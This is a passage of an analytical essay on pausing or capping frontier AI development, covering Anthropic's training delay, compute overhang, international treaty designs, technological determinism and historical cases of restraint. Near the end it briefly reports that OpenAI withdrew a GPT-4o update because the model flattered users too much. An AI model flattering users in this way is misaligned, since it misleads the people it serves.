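Lifland and his colleagues estimate that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think their model slightly underestimates this. The effect is probably so small mainly because research continues during the delay.

The run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improved methods, and probably more chips, than the one planned for November. The new model should therefore be roughly as strong as whatever Anthropic would have been ready to train in January without the pause. In the meantime, its researchers can run experiments and continue post-training the models they have. Apart from lost sales, Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of using the new model for research.

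The loss from a delay depends on how much that help speeds up research, as some hypothetical numbers illustrate. If the new model made research 5 to 7 percent faster, a company that went without it for 42 days would lose 2 to 3 days of work. If it made research 50 percent faster, the company would fall about two weeks behind. A speedup of 5 to 7 percent looks small for a new generation of models, given METR's estimates that AI help already adds 30 to 80 percent to the old rate of progress. But further post-training of existing models would supply some of the same help during the delay, so the loss could still be only days.

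A shorter restriction can have a larger effect if it applies to the research itself. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. In Lifland's model, if the company kept this up while AI research was being automated, it would delay an AI that can do all AI research by about two weeks, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

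Amodei wants a law that requires a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. By the same modelling, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions, based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports the idea but thinks the wait should be longer.

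In both cases the delay is about one waiting period at the earlier milestone and nearly two at the later one. The delay grows because progress speeds up in the model. A developer whose AI research assistants are two weeks out of date loses little while AI improves slowly, but much more once AI does most of the research and improves a lot in two weeks.

The 2 to 3 day figure describes a company that postpones one stage of training while its researchers keep working, so it isn't evidence that pauses don't work. In a research freeze, nobody would be improving methods or running experiments, so the run that eventually began would use the same methods as the one planned earlier. A six-week freeze that covered all developers should therefore delay dangerous capabilities by close to six weeks, though new chips could shorten the delay somewhat if they kept arriving during the freeze.

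Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unlike Lifland, he is talking about a company's position against its competitors. Customers compare the models on sale, so if Anthropic's next one comes out six weeks late, a competitor may have the best model for those six weeks. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. In September, after both companies had paused some training, Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers would leave. The delay can therefore hurt Anthropic commercially and still do little to postpone dangerous AI.

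### Designs that also stop research

Proposals for a stricter pause try to restrict the work that continued in 2026. The AI Futures Project would first require companies to spend all their compute on outside customers and leave idle any chips those customers didn't need. A company could try to get around this by having a friendly customer generate training data with the company's model and send it back, so the proposal also bans buying AI-generated data from outside and training on records of customers' use.

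The rule still wouldn't prevent progress from stored training data or from engineers' work on cheaper inference. The group sees the rule as a stopgap until regulators can safely let some training resume.

Its longer-term plan caps research compute. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Safety work often improves capability too, so companies would have to publish the code and results, with few exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group still assumes that the safety work would improve capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

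That makes about 10 percent in all. OpenAI spent about half of its compute on research and training in 2025, so the rule would cut a company like that roughly fivefold. In the growth models, a tenfold cut causes about a sixfold slowdown. But the permitted amount would grow with the company's total compute. If that total tripled every year, permitted research compute would be back at the old level in about 18 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related weakness, that a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when time is less valuable. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would not loosen as total compute grew, though companies would press harder to have it raised.

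Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress little while AI contributes little to research, but much more if AI research starts to speed itself up. People who doubt that this will ever happen could accept the rule easily, since by their own forecast it would hardly slow anyone down. The rule would be difficult to enforce because auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research.

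The most restrictive of these designs is a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at everything. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. The draft sets these limits on new training:

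| Computation used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |

The ban would cover models well below the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training it again in the same way would be illegal, though people could still use it. To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how they were being used. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power in one place outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

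Limits on training alone would weaken every year, because better methods get more out of each operation. If software efficiency tripled annually, a run of 10^24 operations in three years would match a run 27 times as large today. At the 1.57-fold annual rate that Patel and Han measured on fixed budgets, it would match one about four times as large. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances frontier AI and research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as ways to spread a training run over many small sites.

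The research ban would turn a training cap into something close to a research freeze, but it is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. A large data centre uses a lot of power and is hard to hide, whereas a few people can work out a promising idea on a whiteboard. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as technical checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of verification but leaves open what exactly the agreement should forbid. That choice, including whether to forbid work on cheaper inference, would determine how much progress continued.

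The designs also differ in how long they could last. The AI Futures Project thinks a purely American slowdown could last at most a year or so before China caught up, whereas an international agreement could last years and possibly decades. Scher and colleagues also envision their agreement lasting decades, but say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

### What builds up under a cap

A compute overhang is the room to scale up training quickly once a restriction ends. It hardly matters after a six-week pause but could be large after a pause of several years.

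Suppose a law forbids any training run larger than today's largest, and then lapses after two years. Redwood Research estimated that frontier training runs grow about 4.5-fold a year. Without the law, the largest run after two years would therefore be 4.5², or about 20, times today's size. The table gives the size of the largest run in multiples of today's, under three assumptions about what happens after the law lapses.

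| Year | No cap | Full catch-up | Half of the delay made up | Growth resumes at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, cap ends | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 410 | 410 | 91 | 20 |
| Lasting delay | None | None | 1 year | 2 years |

In a full catch-up, developers would fit three years of growth into the year after the cap ended. If growth only resumed at the old rate, they would permanently remain two years behind where they would have been without the cap.

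A twentyfold jump would take a lot of hardware. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the stock would be 6.8 times as large when the cap ended. If investors saw less reason to buy chips under the cap and held spending level, the stock would be only about 2.8 times as large. Developers could give a larger share of their chips to training, or train for longer, but many would probably need more than a few months to return to the old trend.

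The jump in ability would be smaller than the jump in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent, so 20 times the compute would lengthen it about fourfold. That is about 14 months of progress at the seven-month doubling time they assumed. With 2.8 times the compute, the horizon would grow only 1.6-fold. Better methods would add little to the jump, since developers would already have used them in the runs the cap allowed.

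Progress is most likely to rebound after a training cap or a research freeze, because chipmakers could keep producing chips during either one. A research freeze would at least keep better methods from accumulating along with the chips. Flat compute or a capability plateau would leave no overhang, meaning no stock of unused resources that could speed up progress afterwards.

The AI Futures Project worries more about a rapid catch-up with international agreements than with American rules, because an agreement could last long enough to leave a lot of computing power unused for AI development. If the agreement collapsed, this compute, which the group calls "dry tinder", could allow a very fast advance. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither side could count on using the stored chips to race ahead.

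### Catching up, or starting again from the same place

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if progress can return to roughly where it would have been. Unused chips make no difference if governments keep the cap and can enforce it. If governments lift the cap slowly, developers have to scale up slowly.

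A cap could end suddenly if the law expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it because a foreign competitor seemed to be getting ahead. Some of these events are foreseeable, so AI Impacts advises policymakers to plan from the start for what will replace the cap, such as a ceiling that rises gradually or safety tests for large training runs.

It is harder to judge whether progress could return to the old trend. AI Impacts suggests asking how good a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then progress depends mostly on compute, and developers with enough chips could make up lost time quickly. If it would have been much worse, developers would also need what researchers learned in the years between. If software efficiency triples each year, five years of better methods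 are equivalent to about 240 times as much compute, which suggests that the 2018 model would have been much worse.

Researchers could keep improving methods under a cap, but they would miss some lessons. Developers learn how to do a very large run partly by doing a slightly smaller one first, and a cap would prevent those intermediate runs. Researchers might also pass over methods that show their full benefit only in large runs. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 shows that a very large run can disappoint.

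AI progress also leads to further progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and speed up research by doing some of it. A cap weakens these effects for as long as it lasts, which makes a full return to the old trend less likely. The financial effect may be modest, though, because companies could use idle research chips to sell more access to their existing models.

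Researchers with no larger runs to prepare might also work on better methods and so make up some of the lost progress. AI Impacts doubts this, arguing that people and money don't move easily from one kind of work to the other. OpenAI's summer restrictions show that chips, at least, can be reassigned within a week, but those chips moved between models the company was already training. That is a much smaller change than switching from scaling up to inventing new methods.

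AI Impacts concludes that progress after a pause would fall somewhere between catching up fully and resuming at the old rate, but doesn't say where. It doubts that history offers a good precedent, which would be a technology that depended on one steadily growing input, as AI depends on training compute, until something outside the field interrupted that growth. China's record under export controls shows that followers can catch up fast when they have a leader to learn from, but after a worldwide cap there would be no such leader.

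The same uncertainty explains the disagreement about Anthropic's six weeks. If a developer returns to its old path after a pause, it loses little of its lead and the pause delays progress little. If it carries on from where it stopped, it loses the whole period. In Lifland's modelling of one short pretraining delay, developers catch up almost fully, and only 5 to 7 percent of the delay remains. For a two-year cap on all developers, a middle case seems more likely, with perhaps half of the delay made up and the rest permanent. That is a guess, but both extremes require unlikely assumptions. Full catch-up would mean that developers had lost nothing by going two years without a larger run, and no catch-up would mean that they got no benefit from the chips they had gained.

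### A later date or a faster finish

People who oppose a pause on safety grounds sometimes say that the catch-up afterwards would leave the world worse off than if nobody had paused. In the worked example, even with a full catch-up, training runs never get larger than they would have been without the cap, so dangerous capabilities would arrive no earlier. The harm would have to come from the speed of the catch-up, with developers moving through several levels of capability in one year instead of three.

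A two-year pause could do serious harm if two years' worth of progress then followed in a few months. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable just before models become very dangerous, because researchers then have stronger models to study and to help with safety work, and governments can see more clearly what they are dealing with. Such a pause would add time early and leave less of it for that later period. The earlier years still have some value. Anthropic is using its six weeks to improve its security, and a country could use two years to make its laboratories much harder to steal from.

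A cap can also change who reaches the dangerous levels. While it holds the leaders back, other developers can reach the same level, so more companies would be at the front when the cap ended. A cautious leader would then have less room to slow down again. This problem would remain even if developers never caught up with the old trend.

Lifting the cap gradually would avoid most of the rebound. In the example, suppose that after the second year the government let the maximum size of training runs grow ninefold a year, twice the old rate of 4.5-fold. The limit would take more than four years to return to the old trend, however many chips developers had stored. If the limit grew only at the old rate, the two-year delay would last as long as the rule did.

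## Whether the course of AI is already set

AI would keep changing the world even if training stopped, and people often conclude from this that its course is already set. "Already set" can mean that some effects will occur whatever anyone decides now, that nobody can stop the development of more capable AI, or that present choices make little difference to the outcome. The evidence for continued progress supports only the first claim. A government could also delay stronger models by years by lifting a cap on training slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a set course.

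### Unavoidable effects and open outcomes

If every government banned AI research tomorrow and enforced the ban perfectly, software companies would still have to get security fixes to their users faster than before, because people with copies of GLM 5.3 could still turn those fixes into attacks. But the ban would stop AI development and change much else, including whether anyone ever built an AI that could do all AI research.

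Choices can also greatly affect how much good a technology does, even when nobody can stop it. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, by the historian Thomas Hughes (1991), compares electricity in Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 power stations and 10 different frequencies, and Londoners paid more and used less. British engineers were as good as American ones and could buy the same equipment. Hughes traces the difference to laws Parliament passed from 1882 onwards, which kept each supply within old parish and county boundaries.

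In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller makes the same point about the end of the British Empire. America, India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Keller believes that technology largely determines what societies are like, but still thinks it matters how they get there.

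### How much warming is already committed

Climate scientists face a similar ambiguity when they ask how much future warming is already "committed", because the answer depends on what they assume will stop.

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that holding greenhouse gas concentrations at their 2000 level would still leave the 2090s about 0.6°C warmer than 1980–1999, because oceans heat up slowly. But oceans and plants absorb carbon dioxide, so concentrations stay constant only if people keep emitting some. If emissions stop completely, concentrations fall, which roughly cancels the delayed warming. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models in 2020 and found an average temperature change of −0.07°C in the 50 years after carbon dioxide emissions ended, with a range of −0.36 to 0.29°C across the models.

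Another version counts the carbon dioxide that existing power stations, factories and vehicles will emit if they run for a normal lifetime. In 2019, Dan Tong and colleagues estimated these emissions at about 658 billion tonnes, or from 226 to 1,479 billion under other assumptions about how long and how heavily people use the equipment.

| What people hold fixed or stop | What follows for the climate | Nearest case in AI |
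|---|---|---|
| Concentrations stay constant | Warming continues for decades | Flat compute: research goes on and models keep improving |
| Emissions stop | Little further warming, but little cooling | Research freeze: the best models stay about as capable as they are |
| Existing equipment runs for its normal life | Large further emissions | Existing chips keep running models for customers |

The claim that "ten more years of change are baked in" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what has stopped. The comparison also shows that a commitment can depend on people's choices. The 658 billion tonnes are committed only if nobody closes a power station early, and the output of today's AI chips is committed only if their owners keep them running. Unlike the warming from carbon dioxide, which happens without anyone's consent, much of AI's future effect depends on decisions such as a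 hospital's choice to use a model.

### Why technologies become hard to change

Hughes coined the phrase "technological momentum" for the way large technical systems become harder to redirect as they grow. In his account, society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but the balance shifts as the system matures. The Society Pages attributes this to the commitments people build up, such as money invested in factories and careers that depend on them. Equipment also preserves old decisions. Hughes wrote, in a passage quoted in Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum*, that durable objects "project into the future the socially constructed characteristics acquired in the past".

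Momentum makes change difficult but not impossible. London's disordered electricity supply lasted for decades, until Parliament created a national grid in 1926 and imposed a standard frequency. Examples of people redirecting large, old systems as easily as new ones would be evidence against the theory.

Path dependence is a more precise idea. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if much earlier events, including accidents, can strongly influence its outcome. His example is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already used a simple model to show how this can happen even when everyone chooses rationally.

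In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer who prefers A gets a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the same technology. This buyer will choose B if

8 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of B) > 10 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of A)

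which happens once B is more than 20 buyers ahead. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead only grows. Whether A or B gets that far ahead depends on the order in which buyers happened to arrive.

Arthur calls an outcome flexible if even a tiny change in the benefits can alter later choices. A locked-in outcome is not flexible in this sense, but a large enough change can still reverse it. In the example, winning back the buyers who prefer A takes a subsidy of just over 1 when B leads by 30, and just over 8 when B leads by 100. People can also escape lock-in by all switching together. Arthur illustrates lock-in with an island where drivers settle by chance on one side of the road. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on September 3, 1967, and small payments to individual drivers could not have achieved that.

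Critics define lock-in more strictly, according to an account on FindLaw, as being stuck with something inferior when people know of a better alternative and could switch at little cost. By that definition, QWERTY is a doubtful case because historians dispute that it was worse than its rivals. In AI, the Transformer could be the best design anyone has found, or it could be a case of lock-in, since chips, software and expertise have developed around it and a new design would start without that support.

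If early accidents can decide which technology wins, as path dependence implies, then the outcome was open at the start and early choices matter more than later ones. Path dependence therefore counts against the idea that the future is fixed, though people sometimes cite it in support.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. He advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. The dilemma would not apply to a technology whose harms were obvious early, or to one that people could still easily control after it had spread. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, come close to the second case. A large industry already depended on them when chemists warned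 in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer, but governments agreed in 1987 to cut their production, and substitutes turned out to be affordable.

### The case that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest case for determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity, like a stream flowing into a valley, will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, and that barriers can only delay this. They run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work, and they end the essay by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

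Their first piece of evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

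Cases where two people independently made the same invention, as Hall and Héroult did, are good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If OpenAI had never existed, another company would probably have built something like GPT-4 within a few years. But Hall and Héroult were both free to work, so their case is weak evidence about the effect of a rule that binds all inventors at once. The sample is also one-sided, because historians can count the inventions that two people made but not those that nobody pursued.

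Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact with each other developed similar technologies. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, currency and a bureaucracy much like their own. Drago, who co-founded an AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism* that people in the region put wheels on toys but never on carts. A society may therefore know a technology and still leave it unused for centuries. Some historians attribute the absence of carts to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed handcarts.

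The argument from competition is stronger. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Barnett and colleagues accept that many countries have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They also accept that nobody has cloned a human, but say cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage. Their claim therefore applies to technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute.

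Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since whenever people give up a technology, a determinist can say afterwards that it wasn't decisive. The objection is fair unless determinists name the decisive technologies in advance. Barnett and colleagues name one, nuclear weapons, so their claim can be tested in at least one case.

They also argue from the economic payoff. AI could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would fall far behind. Tools that assist people would lose to full automation, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without a thousand cleaners. The payoff is a good reason to expect companies and governments to keep wanting more capable AI, but it doesn't determine when they get it, how safe it is or who controls it.

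Barnett and colleagues concede that it may be possible to delay or regulate AI. Full automation in 2035 under the control of one company and full automation in 2080 after decades of safety research would both fit their prediction. Even if every premise is true, their argument supports the claim that nobody can stop AI forever, but it gives little support to the claim that present choices make little difference.

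### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint in developing technology is normal. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or declined out of caution, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human genetic engineering. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. In 1974 biologists organised a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in 1975.

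Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, so the delay suggests that people don't always pursue a technology promptly, even when it would be enormously valuable.

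AI Impacts, where Grace works, has studied three cases in detail and gives their dates in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Opposition to nuclear power led to the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors. Geoengineering could offset global warming for perhaps $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits worth a thousand times that, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked most experiments. The third case is vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which ethics boards have kept rare since 1974.

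AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies the main weakness of this evidence. The benefits were huge for society, but it is unclear how much of them any one company or country could have kept. A firm that cooled the planet, for example, couldn't charge everyone who benefited. AI developers can charge their customers, so they have a much stronger reason to continue. AI also has a large workforce already, whereas the taboo on geoengineering took hold when few people worked in the field. That taboo was also fragile, since the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006.

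Grace's cases refute the idea that people always pursue valuable technologies, but they don't show that rival governments would give up a technology they expected to decide a war.

### Whether rivals could agree to hold back

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, examined that harder case in a 2026 essay. People often describe competition in AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

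In his example, your country faces a 50 percent risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence alone, and 60 percent if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 percent and neither side dominates afterwards. If extinction is worth 0, a future led by your country is worth 1, and a future led by the rival is worth w, then racing alone is worth 0.5. Holding back together is worth 0.9 × (1 + w)/2, assuming it leads to a future valued halfway between those two. Holding back is better whenever w is above about 0.11. If racing alone carried only a 30 percent risk, w would have to be above about 0.56.

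The disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is and how much it fears a world led by its rival. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race anyway. Kulveit makes a related objection to Mechanize's determinism, arguing that humanity coordinates poorly now but could get better at it.

Governments willing to make an agreement would still have to enforce it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing rules within one country and about controlling chips, because so few companies can make them. He worries most about secret research on better methods. If software efficiency doubled every eight months, a hidden project with 1 percent of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about four and a half years. At the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured, it would need about ten years, though AI that does research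 could shorten that.

A long agreement would also need a way to approve new models that passed safety tests. Inspectors would have to see the developer's most valuable secrets, and neither the United States nor China would trust an international body to keep those secrets from the other. Policing research worldwide might require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

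That is very different from Mechanize's stream metaphor, but both accounts expect restraint to fail eventually. Carlsmith thinks the years gained could decide whether humanity survives, because researchers could use them to make AI safe.

### Bombs, germs and codes

Barnett and colleagues chose nuclear weapons as their test because nothing else is nearly as powerful. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and had dismantled them by 1991. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Determinists are right that nuclear weapons still exist, and they can argue that American protection gave many allies a substitute. But treaties, alliances and pressure kept dozens of capable countries from building a bomb, and a world with 25 nuclear powers would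 probably have been far more dangerous.

Biological weapons are a better test of Carlsmith's worry about hidden research. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and governments agreed a worldwide ban in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but was able to run an enormous secret programme at many sites because the treaty had no effective means of inspection. A ban on AI research could fail in the same way. But the American decision counts against simple determinism, since the United States gave up a class of weapons while its main rival was still developing them.

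In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. It treated encryption software as a munition and in 1993 proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials unscramble messages. The chip plan collapsed within a few years, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of its export rules. Anyone could copy the software over the internet and run it on an ordinary computer.

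Restraint worked best on technologies that needed rare materials and large plants, and worst on those that were only code. Training a leading AI model resembles enriching uranium because it requires a large facility, in this case a data centre, but a finished model is as easy to copy as encryption software. The encryption case is therefore a good guide to whether governments could withdraw a model that already exists, but not to whether they could stop the next large training run.

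### What people can still undo

Releasing a model's weights is the hardest step to undo. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept their copies. Published methods are just as permanent. Google described the Transformer in 2017, and its rivals have used the design ever since. After a release or publication, a developer can only keep its next model or method private. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can stop one from spreading, which makes the decision to release a model unusually important.

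Governments can control chips more easily. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, when it had nearly half of the world's computing power for mining bitcoin. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that its share fell to zero that summer, then recovered to about a fifth by early 2022 as miners went underground or hid their location. The ban greatly reduced mining in China but did not end it, and many machines moved abroad. Clark quotes researchers who want governments to start tracking AI hardware soon because doing so will only get harder.

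Companies can also pay to get out of contracts. In early 2025 analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of American data centre capacity. But another customer can lease that capacity, so the world's supply of computing power needn't shrink.

Products and access rules can change within days. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there at the end of March 2023 and let it return four weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes. Companies can raise prices as easily as they can cut them, but customers who have built a business on cheap AI will resist. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, user complaints led it to restore the model for paying customers within days.

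Workplace practice changes more slowly, but firms can go back. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. It could do so easily because many people still knew the job. Going back would cost much more for a firm that had redesigned its whole business around AI, as factory owners once rebuilt around electric motors, and after ten or twenty years the firm might struggle to find anyone to train the new staff.
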